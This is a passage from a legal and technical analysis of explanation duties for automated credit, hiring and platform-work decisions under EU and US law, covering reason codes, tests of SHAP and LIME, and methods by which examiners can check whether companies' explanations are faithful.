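Whether Article 86 covers an older system will depend largely on what counts as a significant change in design. The original preamble of the AI Act equates such a change with a substantial modification. The Act defines that term by reference to the provider's initial conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, which a system from 2026 may never have had. A bank that retrains the same type of model on new data every few months could argue that the model's design stays the same, even though retraining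 can change the reasons for its refusals. Two customers of different banks could then be refused for the same reasons, but only the one whose bank bought a newer system could rely on Article 86.

Neither the recitals of the amending regulation nor the text of Article 86 on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk states when the right begins. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, though these would not bind the courts. It published a draft in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 August 2027 as the deadline for the final version.

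### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The amendment of the AI Act did not change the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. Its draft rewrites Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. It also clarifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks could then automate refusals with less legal risk. Article 15 would keep the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", so the Court's interpretation in CK's case would remain relevant, possibly for more people than today.

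Another part of the proposal could make explanations harder to obtain by letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Under current law, people do not have to give a reason for their request. In 2023, the CJEU ruled in favour of a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist. If a rejected loan applicant wanted an explanation as evidence for a discrimination case, the lender might object that this is not a data protection purpose. The applicant could answer that the GDPR requires companies to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and that an explanation is how they find out whether the lender did.

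## What credit, employment and other sectoral rules require

The GDPR phrase "meaningful information" lets a European bank decide how many reasons to give and whom to compare the customer with. US credit law gives lenders less discretion. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, either in the adverse-action notice or on request. The lender may not cite only a low score.

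The official interpretation of Regulation B also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out, the notice doesn't have to state how or why a factor counted. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short. Omitting that detail leaves less room for error, but the applicant also learns less.

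The interpretation allows a creditor to find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. This limits the choice of reference data but still leaves some. Even comparisons with two different groups of people who narrowly passed can produce different main reasons, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

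### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually express their reasons as reason codes, standard phrases such as "Limited credit experience". Regulation B's sample form lists more than twenty. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, explain that lenders use such broad phrases to reduce legal uncertainty and to avoid revealing how they assess applicants. A typical conversion has five steps:

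1. Calculate how many points each input cost the applicant compared with the chosen group.
2. Discard the inputs that helped the applicant.
3. Assign each remaining input to a reason code.
4. Add up the points under each code.
5. Print the codes with the highest totals, usually no more than four, because the official interpretation discourages longer lists.

The table shows invented figures for one refused applicant.

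| Input | Points lost | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 14.0 | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others |
| Debt relative to income | 9.0 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
| Age of oldest account | 6.0 | Limited credit experience |
| Years at current address | 3.1 | Length of residence |
| Recent applications for cards | 1.8 | Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report |
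| Recent applications for loans | 1.6 | Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report |
| Income | −5.0 (helped) | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |

The fourth reason in the letter is the number of inquiries, with 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 points, so the applicant doesn't learn that time at the address also counted. Time at the address, with 3.1 points, would come fourth if the lender ranked each input separately instead of adding the two for inquiries. It would also come fourth if the comparison group had lived at the same address 0.2 years longer on average, because at two points a year the applicant would then lose 3.5 points for it.

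All these letters name factors that lowered the score. But if the lender forgets the second step and ranks the inputs by size alone, income comes fourth. The letter then cites income as a factor against the applicant, although it counted in the applicant's favour.

The lender could avoid choosing between the address and the inquiries by naming both, since Regulation B doesn't strictly limit the list to four reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is stricter. A lender that uses a credit bureau's score to refuse someone must disclose up to four key factors behind the score in order of importance, plus the number of inquiries if that was a key factor. A small change in an attribution can therefore make two factors swap places on the list.

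### Duties to disclose the data

US law also gives applicants access to some of the data behind a decision. When a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The applicant can then request the file and dispute errors in it, even if the lender's reasons don't mention the incorrect item.

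Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy. The applicant can then correct an error such as a false criminal record. But the employer doesn't have to say which item mattered, so the applicant may not discover that a hiring model lowered their score because of a career gap. The duty also applies only if the employer's information counts as a consumer report, which is less clear for a score that software computes from a CV.

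### Federal guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, confirmed in a press release that companies owe applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, so lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse (CFPB, 2022). According to Blattner and colleagues, the CFPB also reminded lenders in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) to "validate the accuracy" of their methods for producing the notices that give these reasons, especially methods that approximate a model, but did not specify how.

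In a second circular, first released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders can't rely on the sample form when its phrases don't accurately or specifically describe the reasons for a decision. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, giving "income insufficient" as the reason would probably be unlawful. A lender whose model uses unusual data therefore can't pick the closest phrase, as employees of the student lender Earnest allegedly did.

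The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, together with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring. The withdrawal did not change the requirements for specific and accurate reasons, which come from the Act, Regulation B and its official interpretation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices.

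One of the changes makes accurate reasons less useful to some applicants. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, the principle that a neutral criterion can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group. An applicant who learns that their length of residence counted against them can no longer argue under the regulation that this criterion is discriminatory because it disproportionately harms people of their national origin.

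The agency may have returned to its earlier position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with the same message about complex models. But Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, his column doesn't quote the circular, and the circular he describes closely resembles the 2022 one. Lenders shouldn't rely on his column without finding the original.

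### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and colleagues, in a collaboration between the nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, tested how well explanation tools find the reasons for a credit refusal. They trained four models on US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Two were simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, XGBoost and a larger neural network, used hundreds of inputs. The sample was 3,000 people whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10%, which the researchers treated as a refusal. Five companies and four open-source tools each listed four inputs as the reasons for every refusal.

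There was no known correct answer, so the researchers checked the reasons indirectly. First, they looked for other applicants with similar values for the four inputs. If the model accepted many of them, something else must have caused the refusal. Second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also compared the tools' choices with four inputs picked at random. The table shows the average results for the two complex models.

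| How the four reasons were chosen | Similar applicants accepted | Refusals reversed by changing the inputs | Reasons shared by two such tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, only inputs that raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | – |

LIME was barely better than chance in the first test. In the second, it beat random inputs only about half the time, and the predicted risk rose slightly on average. Two SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution without discarding those that had helped the applicant. With these tools, about 19% of similar applicants were accepted, compared with 4% with the other SHAP tools, based on the published averages. One software setting therefore made a large difference, as with the income in the invented example.

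The differences were smaller for the logistic regression, and LIME did better than SHAP in the second test. This makes sense because LIME fits a linear model, and a logistic regression is linear before it converts its score into a probability.

A tool can pass the first test by naming inputs that are merely correlated with the real reasons, because people with the same values for those inputs often share the real reasons too. In the second test, which addresses this weakness, changing the inputs named by the better SHAP tools always reduced the risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with them.

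Even the better SHAP tools agreed on only 1.8 of the four reasons. Blattner and colleagues report that much of the disagreement disappears when they group related inputs, as lenders already do when they assign reason codes, but their results only partly support this. With 14 groups based on the type of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, the same tools agreed on 2.3 reasons. With four groups based on the type of loan, they agreed on 3.1. But much of that agreement could be chance, because with so few groups even the LIME tools' agreement rose from 0.3 to 2.4. A letter that says only "credit card" or "mortgage" would also be too vague to help anyone find a mistake.

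Changing the model had a larger effect. When the better SHAP tools explained the same applicants' results from XGBoost and from the larger neural network, only 30% of the reasons matched, or about 1.2 out of four. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person based on the same credit file and give mostly different lists of reasons, and both lists could be accurate.

The researchers also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For XGBoost, the companies proposed 62 changes per applicant on average, and these led to acceptance in 36% of cases. One tool achieved acceptance in 98% of cases, but it proposed 235 changes per applicant. For more than a third of applicants, the reasons for the XGBoost refusal shared no inputs with the proposed changes. A notice that correctly lists the principal reasons may therefore be poor advice on how to qualify.

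These results are limited because the models were less refined than those lenders use, and the sample included people far from the pass mark, for whom any realistic advice might fail. The company that supplied the data also required the researchers to hide the names of certain inputs, so nobody could translate the results into reason codes. The tests therefore don't cover the step where the address disappeared from the letter in the invented example.

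### What financial supervisors expect

Bank supervisors also want explanations, mainly so that a bank knows when its model might fail. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks should understand the methods, data and limitations of their automated credit models, but the guidelines do not prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. Blattner and colleagues found that oversight in the United States also lacked clear guidance for lenders on the choices that mattered in the tests.

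*State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US state regulators have described how examiners may assess AI, including generative AI. In November, PYMNTS reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Supervisors could add the two FinRegLab tests to such reviews, because neither test requires agreement on a single correct explanation. Without them, a bank may understand its model well enough to manage risk but still send customers poor reasons, because customers never see the documents that the examiner reads.

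### Consumer credit and platform work in the EU

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) lets consumers request human intervention from the lender when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right doesn't require a fully automated decision, so it also covers a refusal by an employee who relied only partly on a score.

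The directive doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give or which comparison group to use, and it doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate. A lender could probably choose between SHAP and counterfactuals. But it would be hard for a lender to meet the duty to explain the effects on the decision by describing the model only in general terms. A court would probably also expect the explanation to match the calculation the lender used, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

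Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France, for example, adopted an ordinance in September 2025. If a state is late, a consumer normally can't rely on the directive against a private bank and has to rely on the GDPR instead, which applies directly.

The Platform Work Directive, Directive 2024/2831, lets people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss the facts and reasons with a trained contact person. If the platform suspends an account, refuses payment or makes a similarly serious decision, it must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" reply.

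Suppose a platform suspends a rider for late deliveries, and the rider replies that the restaurant handed over the food late. The platform then has to answer that objection in writing, which a second SHAP chart would be unlikely to do. If the system was actually reacting to orders the rider had rejected, the platform could discover this through the exchange. It could still defend the suspension with a reason the system never used, but it would have to support that reason with facts.

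The directive also requires platforms to tell workers in advance about the main parameters of their automated systems and the "relative importance" of each, a duty more exposed to unstable explanations. Caraker and colleagues found that such rankings often change when a company retrains its model. A platform that retrains every month might have to update its ranking each time, report ties between similar parameters, or use a model with fixed weights. Member states had to transpose the directive by 2 December 2026, and riders also depend on national law to enforce it against a private platform.

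### Colorado and California

Two US states will have broader rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law on technology that materially influences consequential decisions. Under the new law, adverse outcomes include reduced access to a service and a materially worse price or other term, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Someone who gets a loan at a poor interest rate may therefore be entitled to an explanation.

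Colorado's rewritten AI law gives companies 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision in plain language, explain the technology's role and tell the person how to request technical details, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. This duty is closer to the AI Act's right to explanation than to Regulation B, because a description of the decision need not list the principal reasons. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked Colorado to require reasons specific to the decision, so that people can identify its grounds and investigate possible errors.

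Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted the rules. They extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lawsuit could still delay the law itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that the company xAI had a challenge pending.

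The attorney general's office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is vague and doesn't bind the office. If the office keeps to this approach, a lender that gives wrong reasons will face little risk of enforcement at first if it was merely careless or if nobody can prove intent.

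California's rules let people ask how an automated system used their personal information to produce its output about them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside these rules because of limits in the underlying privacy law. One exemption covers personal information subject to federal financial privacy law, including much of the information in a bank's loan files. The California rules are therefore likely to matter more for job applicants than for borrowers.

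### The duties compared

| Law | What the company must explain | To whom | How specific | Accuracy required in terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Principal reasons for refusing credit | Refused applicants | Specific factors, usually up to four | Yes, in the official interpretation | Federal agencies, and applicants in court |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | The creditworthiness assessment and the effects of automated processing | Consumers who ask | Clear and comprehensible | No | National authorities |
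| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions made or supported by automated systems | Platform workers | Written reasons for serious decisions, precise reply after a review | No, but the reply must be substantiated | Data protection authorities and national courts |
| Colorado law | The decision and the technology's role | People with an adverse outcome | Plain-language description | Not mentioned by Bright Defense | Attorney general |
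| California rules | How the system produced its output | Consumers who ask | Enough to understand how it used their data | No | Privacy agency and attorney general |

Regulation B works best against false reasons, because an examiner can check each listed reason against the model. It is less effective against selective omission, because a lender can still choose the comparison group, the grouping of inputs and the model, and each choice can keep a true reason off the list. The Platform Work Directive has no such list, but its review procedure gives workers a second chance to learn what the first explanation left out.

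### Evidence from the letters that companies send

To find out whether specific duties produce more faithful reasons, a regulator could collect refusal letters together with the applications and the exact models behind them. For each letter, examiners would check three things:

- whether the model used every factor that the letter names;
- whether each factor lowered this applicant's score compared with the group the lender chose;
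- whether the letter omits a factor that cost more points than one it includes.

If 5% of the letters contained a false reason, a random sample of 1,000 letters would estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The examiners should separately count omissions caused by using a different but permitted comparison group, because those letters are accurate.

The regulator would also need letters from lenders with a more general duty to explain. A banking group that operates in both the United States and Europe could supply both kinds of letter. Researchers could compare European letters from before and after the Consumer Credit Directive took effect, especially if some countries apply it later than others.

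Such a comparison should record which models the lenders use. Blattner and colleagues observe that developers may design a model around the explanations they will have to give, for example by requiring that a higher income never lowers the score. If American letters turned out to be more accurate, it could be because lenders had chosen simpler models rather than explained complex ones better. The duty would still have worked, but a European regulator that copied only the format of the notice might not get the same result.

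Complaints are a weaker source, because people report only the errors they notice. They are also becoming harder to study, since the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

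## Who can check an explanation

Someone with a single refusal letter can notice very few errors. To find more, they need other people's letters, a way to submit test cases, or the company's code and records.

| Access | Who might have it | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | The applicant | Wrong personal data, or a reason that doesn't fit the applicant | A plausible reason that the system never used |
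| Many letters | Consumer groups, journalists | Contradictions between reasons and decisions | Errors in explanations that apply to few people |
| Query access | Outside examiners | Named factors that had no influence, and unnamed ones that did | Test answers that differ from the ones customers got |
| Code, data and logs | Authorities, court experts | The wrong model, reference data or settings | Alternatives that the company tried but didn't record |

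### One letter

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a refused applicant to someone turned away from a club. If the bouncer objects to white shoes, the guest can check that their shoes are white, but not that the shoes were the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never show whether a remote system used a characteristic its owner wants to hide. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the characteristic would refuse this applicant, so one refusal can't rule out that the system uses such a rule.

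The proof assumes that the applicant has only their own data, the decision and the explanation. They can still spot wrong data or an obvious contradiction. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, could see that the credit agency's very good score didn't fit the refusal.

### Many letters

People who pool their letters can look for contradictions. If a club that turned one person away for wearing white shoes admits someone else wearing them, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. If two applicants match in everything a bank says it considers and only one gets a loan, something else made the difference. Such a pair proves that the bank's stated reasons are incomplete, but they may be incomplete even if no one finds a pair.

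This works only if the letters state a rule, and "Your income was too low" usually isn't one. On the scorecard that counts income, debt and years at an address, the applicant with an income of £30,000 scored 22 points and failed. Someone with an income of £25,000, no debt and three years at their address would score 31 and pass. This doesn't contradict the letter, because the second person's points for debt and address made up for their lower income.

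Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters a group needs when each explanation does contain a rule, such as "we refuse people with a short credit history and high debt". The group looks for other people whom the rule covers and counts how often their decisions differ from it. If λ is the smallest share of the population that any of the rules covers, and constants and logarithms are left out, the number of letters n lies between these bounds:

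$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c\varepsilon}}\ \lesssim\ n\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the error the group accepts in its result, γ is the share of wrong predictions that makes an explanation unacceptable, and c is a constant. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Below the lower bound, every checking method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong result for some model and set of explanations.

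If a rule covers applicants with a short history and high debt, and 16% of applicants fit that description, about 160 of 1,000 random explanation letters will be useful for checking it. If a rule covers one person in 100,000, a group checking it needs about three million letters to find 30 people it covers. Explanations of complex models can be narrower still. In an artificial example with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that for some cases a straight-line explanation either fails for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 inputs.

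These results assume a random sample of all applicants, whereas a group of complainants consists mostly of people who were refused. The results don't apply to SHAP, which doesn't define a region where its explanation should hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that rules for simple tables with few inputs can be checked. For rules that predict the same decision for everyone they cover, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports their finding that narrow explanations require very large samples to check.

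Selective choice is even harder to detect in counterfactual letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect it if the company might have used any model, any method and any criterion for ranking the results. Narrowing these possibilities helps. For example, a bank might say it uses a scorecard with a fixed number of points for each pound of income or debt. If one letter implies that £8,000 of income is worth £4,000 of debt, and another implies that it is worth £1,000, no such scorecard can have produced both.

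### Testing a simple model that stands in for the real one

Sometimes a company explains many decisions at once by giving an examiner a simple model that imitates the real one. Aïvodji and colleagues found that a misleading imitation can also fit new cases, so testing it on people outside the group that complained may not expose it. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) instead compare the simple model's errors between groups. The examiner needs the complainants' data and decisions and the ability to query the simple model, but not access to the real one.

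Suppose a bank accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. The table shows two invented imitations of its model.

| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap | Agreement with the bank, men and women alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | – |
| Honest imitation | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 90% |
| Misleading imitation | 50% | 50% | None | 86% |

The honest imitation has the same error rates for men and women. It refuses 10% of the people the bank accepted and accepts 10% of those the bank refused. The misleading imitation refuses 20% of the men the bank accepted but only 5% of the women, and it accepts 5% of the men the bank refused but 20% of the women. Its overall agreement with the bank seems reasonably high, but the difference in error rates between men and women shows that it is misleading.

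Even the honest imitation understates the gap by four points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this always happens when the real model treats groups unequally and the imitation is imperfect but equally accurate for both. If T is the share of the bank's acceptances that it reproduces, F the share of refusals that it turns into acceptances, and Δ_B the real gap, the understatement is

$$\Delta=\Delta_B\,(1+F-T)=0.20\times(1+0.1-0.9)=0.04$$

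An examiner has to decide how large the difference in errors must be before it looks deliberate. In tests on COMPAS data, decision trees imitated a random forest, and halving the gap they showed made this difference four times as large. The test doesn't cover individual LIME or SHAP explanations, and the examiner must know which group each person belongs to. A consumer group would normally need its members' explicit consent to use data on their ethnicity. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets more companies process such data to find bias, but only where strictly necessary, and its recitals mention providers and deployers, not consumer groups.

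### Query access

An examiner who can submit cases can create a matching pair, rather than search for one, by changing only the sex or the debt in an application. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner no longer needs the explanation. But the examiner can also use these tests to check whether the company told its customers the truth.

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many tests an examiner needs to notice that hidden characteristics influence a decision. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and chose four characteristics that a bank might want to hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They gave each of 50 applicants these characteristics from each of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that an examiner needs 160 tests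 to be 99% confident of noticing the influence of all four, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. A simple calculation from the average rates gives lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700. An authority could run either number of tests in minutes, but a company could block an applicant who tried.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes similar tests for language models. The model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and a verifier replaces the factors with other values to see whether the answer changes. The result depends on the values chosen, since raising an income by £10,000 may change the answer when raising it by £1,000 would not. The paper also examines when truthful reporting is still the best strategy if the report affects what the verifier tests. An examiner who tests only the factors listed in a letter will miss any that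 the letter omits, so some tests should cover unlisted factors.

An examiner with query access also has to assume that the model gives them the same answers as it gives customers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which a developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different case. They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each, and used a neural network as the auditor, which had to recognise the false answers. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions, it did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, however much data or computing it had. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers raised it by another 0.11. A better auditor might have done more with the same access, and the experiment tested the detection of false answers, not false explanations.

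Outside data can partly replace deeper access. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the audit interface's answers with a second source, even if the two don't match perfectly. That source could be a lender's past refusals. If the interface gives a different decision for 1% of those applications, resubmitting 300 of them has a 95% chance of revealing at least one discrepancy. The examiner would then have to rule out innocent causes, such as a newer version of the model.

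### Code, data and logs

An examiner who has the original model, reference data, settings and random seed can recompute the explanation and compare it with the letter. This reveals letters that describe the wrong model, and cases where the lender compared the customer with a different population than it claims. It can also reveal whether the lender chose explanations selectively, but that depends on how many cases the examiner checks.

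Using census data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that generated ten counterfactuals per person and avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the company declared that it always chose the nearest counterfactual, the examiner could see that it hadn't. When it declared that it chose the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked correct, but in 8 of the first 100 there was a counterfactual with fewer changes. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would miss the problem 43% of the time, and a sample of 36 would miss it 5% of the time.

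Even full access doesn't show which other methods and settings the company tried before declaring its procedure. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over trying to detect selection afterwards.

### What the Vienna expert asked for

A court-appointed expert in CK's case drew up a list to define how much information a person needs to check a score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court believed that only this list would let anyone verify the information. The table applies the list to an invented customer with 33 points.

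| Item on the list | What the customer could verify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data used | Whether the records are correct | Twelve years at her address |
| Intervals | Whether she received the right value for her data | Ten years or more earn 80 points |
| Value for each factor | Which facts helped or harmed her | Age 90, address 80, neighbourhood 10 |
| Formula | Whether these values produce her score | 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.7 × 10 = 33 |
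| Scores from six months before and after | Whether the agency used the same formula for others | Someone with values of 40, 60 and 80 should score 70 |

The first four items can be consistent with one another and still be false. Suppose the agency actually ignores age and gives the address a weight of 33% and the neighbourhood 67%. This customer would still get about 33 points, so the agency could send her the formula in the table and her arithmetic would match. But the other person in the last row would get about 73 points under the real formula, not 70. The list of scores would therefore show that the formula she received is false, if the list also contains the other people's values and the agency hasn't altered it.

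A list that covers a full year also helps show whether the agency changed its formula around the time of her request. The list can't show whether a weight of 70% for the neighbourhood is fair, or whether the phone operator received the same score. It also suits simple scores better than complex models. A customer couldn't work through the formula for a model made of several hundred decision trees, and an expert would do better to resubmit the listed people's data to the model.

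### Trade secrets and other people's data

The list would give CK information about other customers, and the agency regarded its method as a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula could easily meet these conditions.

The Court of Justice held that a company must give the disputed information to the competent data protection authority or court if it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. That body, not the company, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, because a country can't fix the outcome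 of the balancing in advance.

A court could, for example, let CK see her own values and their weights but keep the intervals for other customers secret. The Vienna court had also suggested replacing other people's names with pseudonyms, or showing their data only to the authority or court.

The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it left part of the Vienna court's question open. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court must also verify that the company's information is accurate, and what CK should receive if that information differs from what the company told her. In its answer, the Court mentioned only the balancing of interests. A judge could therefore decide correctly which parts of a formula CK may see, even if no one has tested whether the company used that formula.

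### What authorities can demand

Data protection authorities have the power to run that test. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their tasks, carry out audits and, under national procedural rules, enter a company's premises. Their staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company can hardly refuse them access just because its model is secret. An authority can therefore demand the model, the reference data and the logs behind a letter. But it may not have staff who can use them, since even the Vienna court had to appoint an expert to decide what to ask for.

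The AI Act gives a separate role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the original 2024 version of Article 77, they can request any documentation the Act requires for the high-risk systems in Annex III, if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether a company violated fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system. For banks, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

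For the 2026 amendment, the Commission proposed that these bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority, which would obtain them from the company where necessary. A body that wants documents should check the amended article to see whom to ask.

An equality body can obtain only documents that exist. The EU AI Act's main duties to keep technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. After that, deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a customer complains late. The Act also doesn't expressly require companies to record how they computed each explanation. An equality body might learn more by asking the market surveillance authority to test the system by changing an applicant's ethnicity or age and comparing the decisions.

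Under the 2024 text, the market surveillance authority can also demand source code, but only if other tests haven't been enough and it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the technical requirements. Those requirements don't include the right to an explanation in Article 86, so a complaint under the GDPR is the more direct route when a letter gives a false explanation of a fully automated decision.

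### Who has to prove what

A person who complains to a data protection authority doesn't have to prove that the explanation is false. The authority investigates, and the company must be able to demonstrate that it complied with the principles of the GDPR. A bank that didn't keep the model it used for a decision can't recompute the explanation it gave, and the missing evidence should count against the bank. If the authority does nothing for three months, the person can take the authority to court.

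A person claiming compensation has to prove that the violation caused them harm. That can be difficult even if the letter was clearly wrong, because the bank might have refused the loan anyway. In a 2023 data breach case, the Court of Justice held that the company has to prove its security measures were appropriate. The same reasoning could require a bank to prove that its explanation was accurate, but the Court hasn't said so.

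Under EU discrimination law, claimants must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. In 1989, the EU Court of Justice held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to justify it once a woman showed that women earned less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees. In 2012, it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

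Pooled letters can be useful in court even if they can't prove that any single explanation is false. If they show that a lender refuses women more often than men with similar records, the lender may have to open its model to inspection to defend itself. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such rule, so someone who relies only on that article may have to depend on national rules of evidence.

### Cryptographic proofs

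A customer could also check an explanation without seeing the model or relying on an authority. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested looking for cryptographic methods to overcome the limits of a single letter, and Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built one for LIME. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The procedure has four steps:

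1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model's weights. It fixes the LIME settings in the same way or makes them public.
2. The customer submits an application and a random number. The software combines this with a number the bank committed to earlier, so neither side can choose LIME's random variants.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model.
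4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The proof repeats only part of LIME. Instead of fitting the simple model again, it shows that the bank's solution is close enough to the best possible one, which takes less computing.

| | Standard LIME | Variant that starts from the nearest opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | Up to 1.5 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Time to check it | Up to 0.12 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
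| Size of the proof | Up to 13 kilobytes | 18 kilobytes |

Yadav and colleagues made these measurements on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. A phone is powerful enough to check a proof, but a bank that refuses 1,000 people a day would need up to 25 hours of server time a day if it created the proofs one after another. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had only five or six trees. LIME used 300 artificial variants, compared with 5,000 in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples. Larger models and more variants would need more computation, but the experiments don't show how much more.

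The proof would prevent a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation. It would also reduce the conflict over trade secrets, since the customer learns nothing about the model beyond the decision and the explanation. But *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* notes that regulation doesn't yet support such proofs, so a bank has little reason to pay for them.

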